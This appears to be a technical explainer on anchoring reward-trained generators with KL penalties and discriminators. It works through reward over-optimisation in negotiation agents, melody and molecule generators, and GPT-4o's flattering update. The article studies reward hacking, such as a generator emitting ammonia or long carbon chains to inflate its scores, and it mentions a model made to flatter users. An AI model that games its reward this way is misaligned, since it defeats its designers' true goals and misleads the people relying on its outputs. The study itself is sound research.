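# Keeping a reward-trained generator close to its training data: KL penalties, discriminators and reward over-optimisation

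## Why training on a metric pulls a generator away from its data

A generator is a model that produces melodies, molecules, text or images by sampling. Developers often train one in two stages. The generator first learns to imitate a large body of examples. Reinforcement learning then pushes it towards outputs that score well on a metric, such as a set of harmony rules, an estimate of a molecule's solubility or a model of what people like. The score usually rises, but the outputs may become repetitive, malformed or odd. Developers therefore add an anchor, a term in the training that holds the generator near its starting point or its data. One common anchor is a KL penalty, which penalises the generator for departing from a frozen earlier model. Another is a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real examples from generated ones, which rewards outputs that pass as real.

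### From imitation to reward

Mathematically, a generator is a probability distribution over sequences. It builds each sequence one token at a time (a token may be a note, a character of chemical notation or a piece of a word), and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sequence $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

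Many image generators work differently, by removing noise from a picture in stages, but they too define a distribution from which one can sample.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make the sequences in the dataset as probable as possible. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) write the objective as the sum of $\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ over the tokens of each example, averaged over the data. Their model also takes a melody as input, because it generates chords to accompany one. This stage produces the base model.

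Likelihood training makes a model's output fluent but doesn't aim for any other quality. A collection of tunes includes dull ones, and a chemical database includes insoluble compounds as well as soluble ones. The objective gives the model equal credit for reproducing either. Wu and colleagues also point out that composed scores rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them is not trained to recover from its own.

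The second stage is therefore RL fine-tuning, in which the generator is called a "policy", a rule for choosing actions. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, define the other terms for text: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the environment merely appends that token, and the reward arrives when the text is complete. In each round of training, the generator samples an output, a scoring function rates it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, scales each update by the reward minus a running average, which makes below-average outputs less likely. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) clips the update, so that a single step gains nothing from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value. Group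 Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

These algorithms are appealing largely because they don't need a differentiable metric, so the score can come from a chemistry program, a set of rules or a human judge. But the generator no longer trains on the dataset. It learns from its own outputs, weighted by their scores, and stays fluent only where the reward depends on fluency or where the updates happen not to affect it.

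### Agents that stopped writing English

An early experiment at Facebook AI Research shows how quickly a model can lose its fluency when trained on a reward. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls between them. Each player had private point values for the items, totalling 10, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A model trained by maximum likelihood on these dialogues wrote fluent English but bargained badly, because it compromised too readily. The researchers therefore had it practise against a copy of itself, with the points it won as the reward.

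When they updated both copies, the language drifted away from human usage. Lewis's slides on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, give "balls have zero to me to me to me to me" as one sample of what reward training could produce. Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, an account for general readers, described the agents as having developed their own language, which overstates what that line shows. The reward depended only on the final division of the items, so two networks that changed together could drift from English without losing reward.

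As remedies, the team froze one of the two agents and made one ordinary likelihood update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. The language then stayed good enough for conversation with people, few of whom seemed to realise that their partner was a machine. The agent's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen partner but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5 to 67.3 per cent. Reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand at each turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on humans, who often preferred to end with nothing. The points were a good measure of success; the problem was that the simulated partner gave in more readily than people did.

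### Proxy reward and true reward

The score that training maximises (the proxy reward) only approximates what the designers want (the true reward). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, roughly the behaviour the designers had in mind. Its clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward high average speed, which correl
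ates with short commutes under ordinary driving. When training optimises speed hard, the correlation breaks down, and total commute time ends up longer than under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for this outcome, where the true reward falls below its level under the base policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes over-optimisation as the pattern in which optimising a proxy first improves the true objective and then harms it. A generator can therefore be well past its peak on the true objective and still be better than the base model. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised generator has improved at raising the proxy on new prompts as well as old ones, and the fault lies in the metric.

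Training pushes a generator towards outputs that the metric overrates, even if the metric is right most of the time, for two reasons. First, a learned reward model, or a rule written with normal examples in mind, is reliable on ordinary outputs, but training can move the generator away from them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation moves the generator into regions that the evaluator's training data barely represented, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. Second, training selects for high scores, so even if a metric overrated and underrated outputs equally often, training would amplify the overrated ones and suppress the rest.

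*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that one in a hundred of the base model's outputs is bad. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge mistakenly gives bad outputs +1. On the base model's outputs this judge looks sound. Its mean squared error is only 0.04, and a reviewer who read fifty samples would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no bad outputs. Training to the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When the factor for bad outputs reaches 99, half of what the generator produces is bad. At 1,000 the share is 91 per cent, the judge's average score has risen from 0.01 to 0.91, and the average true reward has fallen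 from −0.01 to −0.91.

The judge in this example is wrong about every bad output, while real judges are wrong about only some. Still, the same concentration appears in trained systems. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Under several reward designs, outputs that a more reliable evaluation rejected were more common among outputs whose proxy reward had risen than among all outputs.

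### What the two anchors hold on to

A KL penalty needs a number for how far the generator has moved, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence provides it. For a generator $\pi$ and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the base model, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To estimate the KL divergence in practice, one samples outputs from the generator, computes how many times likelier each is under the generator than under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. For example, if a generator keeps the reference model's relative probabilities but produces only outputs from a set that the reference model samples a tenth of the time, its divergence is ln 10, or about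 2.3 nats. Training with the penalty maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so each nat subtracts $\beta$ from the objective.

The KL formula is not symmetric, and the usual penalty averages over the generator's own outputs. The penalty is therefore large when the generator produces something the reference model makes nearly impossible, and infinite when the reference model gives that output zero probability. It is much smaller when the generator leaves things out. If a generator drops outputs that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however valuable the lost outputs were. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pavia, shows that maximising likelihood minimises the divergence averaged over the data instead, which is large when the model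 fails to cover real examples. So the first stage of training pushes a generator to cover the whole range of its data, but the usual penalty in the second stage does rather little to preserve that range.

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a given item is real, and using it requires no such formula. Developers train it on real data and the generator's current outputs, then give the generator extra reward when the estimate is high. As the generator changes, they replace the old outputs with new ones and train the classifier further, so that it learns to detect outputs it previously mistook for real data.

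A KL penalty keeps the generator close to a model of the data, rather than to samples of the data as a discriminator does, so the generator inherits the model's faults. Ramamurthy and colleagues saw this on two tasks, writing a sentence that contains given concepts and describing a table. Their raw pretrained model was poor at both, and a penalty that held the generator near it pushed the outputs towards nonsense, as the generator learned to repeat parts of its input. The problem eased when they used a reference model that had first been trained on the task with supervision.

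A discriminator doesn't inherit that problem, but its score is also learned, and a generator may find outputs that score well without resembling the data. It also makes the reward change during training. Wu and colleagues add that a discriminator that improves too fast leaves the generator with no useful signal. But they found that a discriminator easily identified monotonous chord progressions that had satisfied their harmony reward and got past a KL penalty. This difference may arise partly because the KL penalty is small when a generator stops producing some of the outputs that the base policy would produce. Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two techniques by training a discriminator network to estimate a divergence from the base policy, then penalising that divergence.

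### Measuring the drift

Whether an anchor has worked depends on how one measures fidelity to the data, and each of the usual measures has a blind spot.

The most direct check is the log-probability of the generator's outputs under the base model. Researchers often report this as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Before training, sentiment was 0.489 and perplexity 32.2. PPO with a KL penalty raised them to 0.602 and 33.8, and PPO without the penalty raised them to 0.838 and 41.9. The penalty kept the text natural by this measure but gave up about two thirds of the gain in sentiment. Log-probability is poor at detecting repetition, because a phrase that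 has already occurred several times becomes a very probable continuation. It can also suggest that the language has got worse when it hasn't. Lewis and colleagues measured the perplexity of human messages under the trained model and saw it rise from 5.47 to 5.86 after reward training, but they cautioned that the agent might be making different strategic choices in good English.

Diversity scores detect repetitive loops. Common ones measure the proportion of distinct word pairs in the generated text or the entropy of its vocabulary, and versions for music and chemistry count distinct chords or molecules. But random noise also scores high on all of them. Validity checks exclude some of this noise by testing whether an output is well formed, for example whether a string of chemical notation describes a possible molecule. They still accept trivial molecules and repeated copies of the same molecule.

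Human ratings come closest to the true reward, but they have drawbacks. Ramamurthy and colleagues had three people rate each sampled text for quality and fluency on five tasks. The automatic metrics ranked supervised training followed by PPO above supervised training alone on all five, but the raters reversed the order on two, possibly because PPO had exploited the metrics in ways that only people noticed. Raters can also miss problems. The RLHF Book's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes how testers in side-by-side trials preferred the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, although expert testers reported that it "felt off". Raters also tend to judge outputs one at a time, so a generator that gives everyone the same agreeable output can get high ratings from all of them.

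## Melodies and molecules trained with a KL penalty: Sequence Tutor, 2016 to 2017

One of the first generators trained with a KL penalty composed melodies. In 2016 Magenta, a Google project on machine-made music and art, had a recurrent neural network that wrote tunes one note at a time and repeated itself too much. The researchers could turn textbook rules against such repetition into a reward, but they expected that a network trained on the rules alone would settle on a simple tune that satisfied them and lose what it had learned from real songs. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the pretrained network part of the reward. They first called the method RL Tuner, then renamed it Sequence Tutor in the 2017 version, which added an experiment on molecules.

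### A frozen copy in the reward

Training starts from several copies of the pretrained network. One copy learns to choose notes, and a slowly updated duplicate keeps its learning stable. Another copy stays frozen and serves only to compute how probable each note was under the original network. If $s$ is the melody so far and $a$ is the next note, the frozen copy gives a probability $p(a \mid s)$, and the total reward for the note is

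$$\log p(a \mid s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c}$$

Here $r$ is the score from the music rules and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the rules count. A note loses 0.69 points if the frozen copy gives it a probability of one half, and 6.9 points if the probability is one in a thousand. An unusual note therefore needs a higher score from the rules to make up for its larger penalty.

Jaques and colleagues connected this reward to KL control, a technique from control theory in which a system pays for each departure from some default behaviour. Applied to melodies, the objective of KL control is to maximise

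$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{r}{c}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $q$ is the trained generator's distribution over whole melodies and $p$ is the original network's. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the expected reward minus $c$ times the divergence, so $c$ plays the part of the coefficient $\beta$ in the usual KL penalty. A larger $c$ holds the generator closer to the original network.

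### Three training algorithms

The reward with $\log p(a \mid s)$ in it looks like a KL penalty but is only part of one. The negative divergence splits into two terms, as a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The sum is the average log-probability of the generator's choices under the original network. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the generator spreads its probability over many choices and zero when it always makes the same one. Jaques and colleagues tried one algorithm that omits the entropy and two that include it.

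The simplest algorithm is Q-learning. It trains the network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that follows from playing note $a$ now and the best notes thereafter. The network's estimate moves towards the target

$$\log p(a \mid s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the melody after the note and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The resulting policy always plays the note with the highest value. Entropy has no place in this scheme, because Q-learning treats the reward for a given note in a given melody as fixed, while the term $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ changes whenever the generator does. Magenta's *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a blog account of the project, acknowledges the missing term and gives it as the reason for trying the other two algorithms.

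Psi-learning replaces the maximum in the target with a soft version, $\log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$, and samples each note with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi(s,a)}$. The soft maximum restores the entropy term because it equals the largest sum of average $\Psi$ and entropy that any distribution over notes can reach. G-learning leaves the frozen copy's log-probability out of the learned function and adds it back when choosing a note, sampling in proportion to $p(a \mid s)\,e^{G(s,a)}$. Because $\Psi = \log p + G$, the two methods have the same ideal solution, and any difference between their melodies must come from how well training reached it.

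### The optimum under a KL penalty

That ideal solution has a simple form, which also explains the exponential factor in the earlier example of the faulty judge. Treat each complete output $x$ as a single choice. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)} = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right does not sum to one, so divide it by its total, $Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

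$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term of $J$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give this proof and note that earlier work on language models had stated the formula without deriving it.

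The formula gives two outputs with the same reward the same factor, so the anchor preserves their relative probabilities from the base model, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If two melodies satisfy the rules equally well and one was five times as common as the other, it remains five times as common.

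Where rewards differ, a generator can still move far from its base model. Suppose a base model has three possible outputs: an ordinary one with probability 0.6, a better one with probability 0.399, and an exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10, and the 10 is a mistake. At $\beta = 2$ the weights $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ are 0.989, 1.085 and 0.148. Dividing by their total gives the ordinary output 44.5 per cent of the probability, the better one 48.8 per cent and the exploit 6.7 per cent. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are 1.63, 2.95 and 22.03, and the exploit's probability rises to 83 per cent.

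Halving the coefficient has turned the exploit from a minority of the generator's output into most of it, because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential. The exploit overtakes the better output once its extra reward divided by $\beta$, here $8/\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was to begin with, here $\ln 399$ or 5.99. This happens when $\beta$ falls below about 1.34. Rarity offers limited protection because only its logarithm enters the comparison. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer still, an extra 6.9 points of mistaken reward would make up for it at $\beta = 1$.

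By the same formula, if the base model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the generator therefore cannot collapse onto a few outputs. This is true only in the weak sense that no output's probability falls to zero. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exploit has 99.99 per cent of the probability, and the other two outputs share the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, which traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. On that account, a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune its strength.

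The example also shows the effect of leaving out the entropy term. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the output with the highest value of $\log p(x) + r(x)/\beta$. This is the better output at $\beta = 2$ and the exploit at $\beta = 1$, and the generator would produce nothing else. The full penalty gives a mixture of outputs at both values of $\beta$.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

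Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $\pi^*$ as an application of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, a statement of which outputs to expect before any word on their quality. Now imagine a test that an output passes with probability $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. This requires rewards of zero or less, but one can subtract the same constant from every reward without changing the optimum. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each output, given that it passed:

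$$p(x \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This posterior is exactly $\pi^*$. Training under a KL penalty approximates it with a network, which statisticians call variational inference. Jaques and colleagues had already derived their penalty in much the same way, from the control literature, and Korbak and colleagues used the derivation to argue that language-model developers should want the penalty.

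In the three-output example, subtracting 10 from each reward gives 0 for the exploit, −8 for the better output and −9 for the ordinary one. At $\beta = 1$ the exploit always passes, the better output passes about once in 3,000 tries and the ordinary one about once in 8,000. Someone who knows only that an output passed should bet on the exploit. That inference is valid even though the test is wrong, so the Bayesian reading gives no protection against a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues include this among the limits of their account, and concede that the theory offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

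Their main argument is that pure reward maximisation is undesirable for a language model even when the reward is correct, because it puts all probability on the highest-scoring output or shares it among several that tie. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, adds an example from earlier work in which a model earned 1 point for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences earn the point, and a second mention earns nothing extra, yet training converged on a narrow range of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

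Several readers of the forum version disagreed. One thought a model should usually give the answer that looks best, with no randomness, and that developers who want variety should reward it. On this view, staying close to web text is "more of a hack" than a principle, but it is useful in practice because it keeps the generator exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another reader replied that people may never be able to give good feedback for some goals, such as telling the truth on hard questions, and that staying close to existing data would then be an important defence against bad feedback.

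The objection has some force for a system that answers questions, but much less for one that composes tunes or proposes molecules, because a generator that only ever produces one output is useless there, however good that output is. Designers could reward diversity in those fields too, but they would have to specify the kind of diversity they want, which the base model already provides.

More practically, the Bayesian account separates two kinds of failure. The designers may define the wrong target, as in the three-output example, or the training may fail to reach the target they defined. The form of the divergence contributes to the second kind, because training minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalises omissions as lightly as the KL penalty does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse in misspecified models to this asymmetry and suggests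 divergences that reward coverage instead. Sequence Tutor showed both kinds of failure, one in each of its experiments.

### Melodies

For the music experiment, Jaques and colleagues extracted melodies from 30,000 songs and trained a small recurrent network on them. They took their rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint and did not claim that these were enough to make good music. A melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key) and avoid playing one note more than four times in a row. Its highest and lowest notes should each occur only once. After a large leap it should move back in the opposite direction, and it should contain motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes.

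They set $c$ to 0.5 and generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

| Measure | Base model | Q-learning | Psi-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
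| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

Excessive repetition almost disappeared because the penalty was large enough to act as a ban. Each excessive repeat was penalised 100 points, or 200 after division by 0.5, whereas even playing notes at random loses less than 4 points a note in log-probability. A melody with a unique highest note gained only 3 points, given at the end, and all three models did worse on that rule than the base model. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small reward. The discount probably contributed too, because at $\gamma = 0.5$ a reward ten notes away counts for about a thousandth of its value.

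To test whether anchoring the models to a frozen copy of the original network had preserved anything, the researchers trained another model from the same starting weights on the music rules alone. As it learned the rules, the average log-probability of its notes under the frozen copy fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38, per note. The network had 38 actions to choose from, so by the original network's standards, the reward-only model might as well have been playing at random. Starting from pretrained weights had not been enough to preserve what the network had learned about songs. The three anchored models kept a higher average log-probability throughout three million training steps.

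The G-learning model had the highest log-probability, yet more than a quarter of its notes were out of key, against one in a thousand for the base model. A high log-probability can therefore be a poor guide to musical quality. Jaques and colleagues suggest this happened because G-learning multiplies the frozen copy's probabilities directly into each choice, and the frozen copy gives high probability to repeated notes. The model's melodies contained runs of repeated notes, presumably short enough to escape the penalty, and repetition raises log-probability in music as it does in text. G-learning and Psi-learning share an optimum, so the gap between their out-of-key rates, 28.7 and 0.6 per cent, must come from a failure to reach it.

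Q-learning, which lacks the entropy term, did about as well as Psi-learning. This is weaker evidence against the term than it seems, because a loss of variety could easily have gone unnoticed. Every measure in the table describes single melodies rather than comparing them. The researchers also started each melody at random, so a policy that always plays the highest-valued note could still produce many different tunes.

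The researchers collected 192 ratings from crowdworkers, each of whom heard two melodies and said which they preferred and how strongly. The listeners rated all three reward-trained models significantly above the base model (p < 0.001), and Q-learning and Psi-learning significantly above G-learning. These ratings support combining the rules with the anchor, but they don't show how much the anchor contributed, because the study left out the model trained on rules alone. Larger values of $c$ tightened the anchor and kept the log-probability higher, but the researchers chose 0.5 because they thought its melodies sounded better, a judgement that the written reward did not include.

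### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, in which C stands for carbon and N for nitrogen. A network that writes melodies can therefore write molecules with few changes. Jaques and colleagues trained one on SMILES strings and then rewarded it for validity, ease of synthesis, logP and QED. LogP measures how readily a compound dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, rather than water, and QED scores its resemblance to known drugs. They used Psi-learning with $c$ set to 2.85.

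The model learned to exploit this reward. It could repeatedly produce the string "N", which is ammonia, a valid and very simple molecule. It could also write long chains of carbon atoms, such as "CCCCC" or longer, for which the formula returns an unrealistically high logP. The researchers therefore added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon atoms longer than any in that data.

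With those penalties in place, the share of valid strings rose from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent, the average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. QED fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. The generator had moved towards simple, carbon-rich molecules, which are more likely to be valid and score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and these gains outweighed the loss in QED. Jaques and colleagues also point out that the base model gives carbon a high probability, so the KL penalty did little to discourage such molecules.

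The formula for the optimum explains the carbon chains. Adding one more carbon to a chain multiplies its probability in the base model by roughly the chance that another carbon follows, and multiplies the reward factor by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra reward. After a run of carbons, another is rather likely. If the base model gave it a probability of 0.8, the chain's log-probability would fall by 0.22 nats, and at $\beta = 2.85$ an extra reward of 0.64 points per atom would offset that. The formula then sets no limit on the chain's length, because each new atom adds enough reward to make up for the lower probability. Short strings such as "N" are favoured for a different reason. A string's log-probability is a sum over its characters, so a one-character string has few terms to lower it.

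Both exploits were outputs absent from the training data, which an anchor to the data should exclude. But a KL penalty only discourages such outputs, and a reward with no upper limit can outweigh any finite penalty. The hand-written penalties worked by checking the strings against the data directly. However, they covered only the two faults that somebody had noticed, and the generator then produced molecules that were simple without breaking either rule. ORGAN, from the same year, aimed to replace such rules with a discriminator that learned to check realism.

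The quality of the base model also mattered, as it did in the tests by Ramamurthy and colleagues. Fewer than a third of the strings this base model generated were valid. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives the general pattern for language models, which is that a KL penalty preserves diversity when the base model is capable but can hold back learning when it is weak.

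### The anchor as a target

At AstraZeneca, Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticised Sequence Tutor for its dependence on hand-written rules and for the simple molecules it produced even with them. They proposed a different way to use the frozen network, in a system later known as REINVENT. Their base model was much stronger, with 94 per cent of its strings valid. For each molecule $x$ that the generator samples, training reduces the squared gap

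$$\big(\log p(x) + \sigma S(x) - \log \pi(x)\big)^2$$

where $S$ is a score between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ is a constant. The loss gives each molecule a target probability, proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\sigma S(x)}$, which is the KL-penalised optimum with $\sigma$ in place of $1/\beta$. Averaged over the generator's own samples, the gradient of this loss is in fact twice the gradient of the divergence from that optimum. The method looks different from a KL penalty but pulls the generator in the same direction.

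Their first test, generating molecules without sulphur, was deliberately trivial. A valid sulphur-free string scored 1, an invalid string 0 and a molecule with sulphur −1. They compared their method with two versions of REINFORCE, one trained on the score alone and the other on the score plus the log-probability under the base model. The second version leaves out the entropy term, as does the Q-learning version of Sequence Tutor.

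| | Base model | Score only | Score plus log-probability | Target method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur-free | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Average molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| Average calculated logP | 3.36 | 11.3 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Average rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

Training on the score alone produced long carbon chains, which always get the full score because they contain no sulphur. Adding the log-probability lowered the reward for such chains, but the generator then converged on the best single compromise, which was small, simple molecules. The target method removed the sulphur and left the other properties almost unchanged. This is the clearest evidence from the period that the entropy term matters. But the term doesn't help every algorithm. Olivecrona and colleagues found that adding an entropy bonus to the log-probability reward made the model worse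 at producing valid strings.

The target method also came close to its theoretical optimum. With $\sigma$ at 2, the formula multiplies the odds of a sulphur-free molecule over one with sulphur by $e^4$, or about 55. The base model's odds were roughly two to one, so the formula predicts that about 99 per cent of molecules will be sulphur-free, and the experiment gave 98. A harder test rewarded similarity to the painkiller celecoxib, with $\sigma$ at 15, after the researchers had removed celecoxib and its close relatives from the training data. The base model's log-probability was −19.2 for celecoxib and −15.2 for a version that lacks one methyl group. That version's scaled reward was 3.9 lower because it was less similar to the target, which almost cancelled its 4.0 advantage in log-probability. The formula therefore predicts nearly equal shares, and each molecule made up about a third of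 the trained generator's output. Two molecules accounted for two thirds of the output because the reward was so strong and the method came close to the optimum.

The sulphur test helped the anchor by capping the score at 1. A carbon chain earned no more than any other sulphur-free molecule, so it stayed as rare relative to them as it had been in the base model. In the three-output example, capping the reward at 2 would cut the exploit's share at $\beta = 1$ from 83 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The logP reward that Jaques and colleagues used had no such cap. REINVENT's good result is therefore partly due to its capped reward as well as its update rule, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

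*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) describes REINVENT4, an open-source successor that still trains the generator towards the sum of a molecule's score and its log-probability under the base model. In language models, the KL penalty became a standard part of training on human preferences.

The anchor also preserves gaps in the training data. In their last experiment, Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded molecules that a classifier predicted would bind to a dopamine receptor. They trained one base model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without the known binders, then tested how often each generator produced binders that the classifier had not seen in training. Reward training raised that probability by a factor of roughly 250 for both. But the model trained without the known binders was about three times less likely than the other to produce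 them before reward training and still almost three times less likely afterwards, even though the classifier rated the two generators' molecules about equally.

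## Molecules and melodies trained with a discriminator: ORGAN, 2017

A discriminator could in principle find faults that Sequence Tutor's hand-written penalties missed, because it learns from examples how real molecules differ from generated ones. *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models* (Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on molecules and melodies. The generator's reward was a weighted average of a chosen metric and the discriminator's score.

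### Turning a classifier into a reward

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. When the output is an image, the generator turns random noise into pixels and the discriminator estimates the probability that the image is real. Both networks are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to each pixel, and in turn to each of the generator's parameters, would alter that estimate.

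The discriminator's gradient can't be passed directly to a sequence generator, because the generator picks discrete tokens. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a character can't be moved slightly from C towards N. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished sequence. It trained the generator with REINFORCE, using as the score $D(y)$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the sequence $y$ is real.

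The discriminator judges only complete sequences, whereas the generator chooses one token at a time and needs to know which choices helped. SeqGAN estimates this with rollouts. After each token, the generator completes the sequence $N$ times by sampling, and the token's value is the average estimate for those completions:

$$Q(y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y^{(n)}\big)$$

Each $y^{(n)}$ begins with the same $t$ tokens and differs in the rest. The last token needs no rollout because the sequence is then complete. The method takes a lot of computation. With ten completions per token, a 50-character string requires 490 extra strings, and the discriminator has to score them all.

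Training starts with maximum likelihood on real sequences, after which the generator and the discriminator take turns to train.

ORGAN keeps this procedure and changes the reward to

$$R(y) = \lambda\, D(y) + (1-\lambda)\, O(y)$$

where $O$ is the metric, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives SeqGAN, and setting it to 0 gives training on the metric alone. ORGAN also divides the reward for a repeated sequence by the number of copies, so ten copies of one molecule earn a tenth of the reward each.

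Guimaraes and colleagues also tested a variant based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the generator's distribution into that of the data. In this variant, $D$ outputs a score instead of a probability, and the score can change only at a limited rate between one sequence and another. Training maximises the difference between the average score on real data and the average score on generated data, and this difference estimates the distance. The researchers chose this variant for stability, since a classifier that perfectly separates real from generated sequences gives the generator little to learn from.

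### The best possible discriminator

An ordinary discriminator trains to maximise the average of $\log D(x)$ over real data plus the average of $\log(1-D(x))$ over generated data. For a single output $x$, with probability $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ in the data and $\pi(x)$ under the generator, the contribution to that total is

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + \pi(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}/D = \pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

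$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+\pi(x)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

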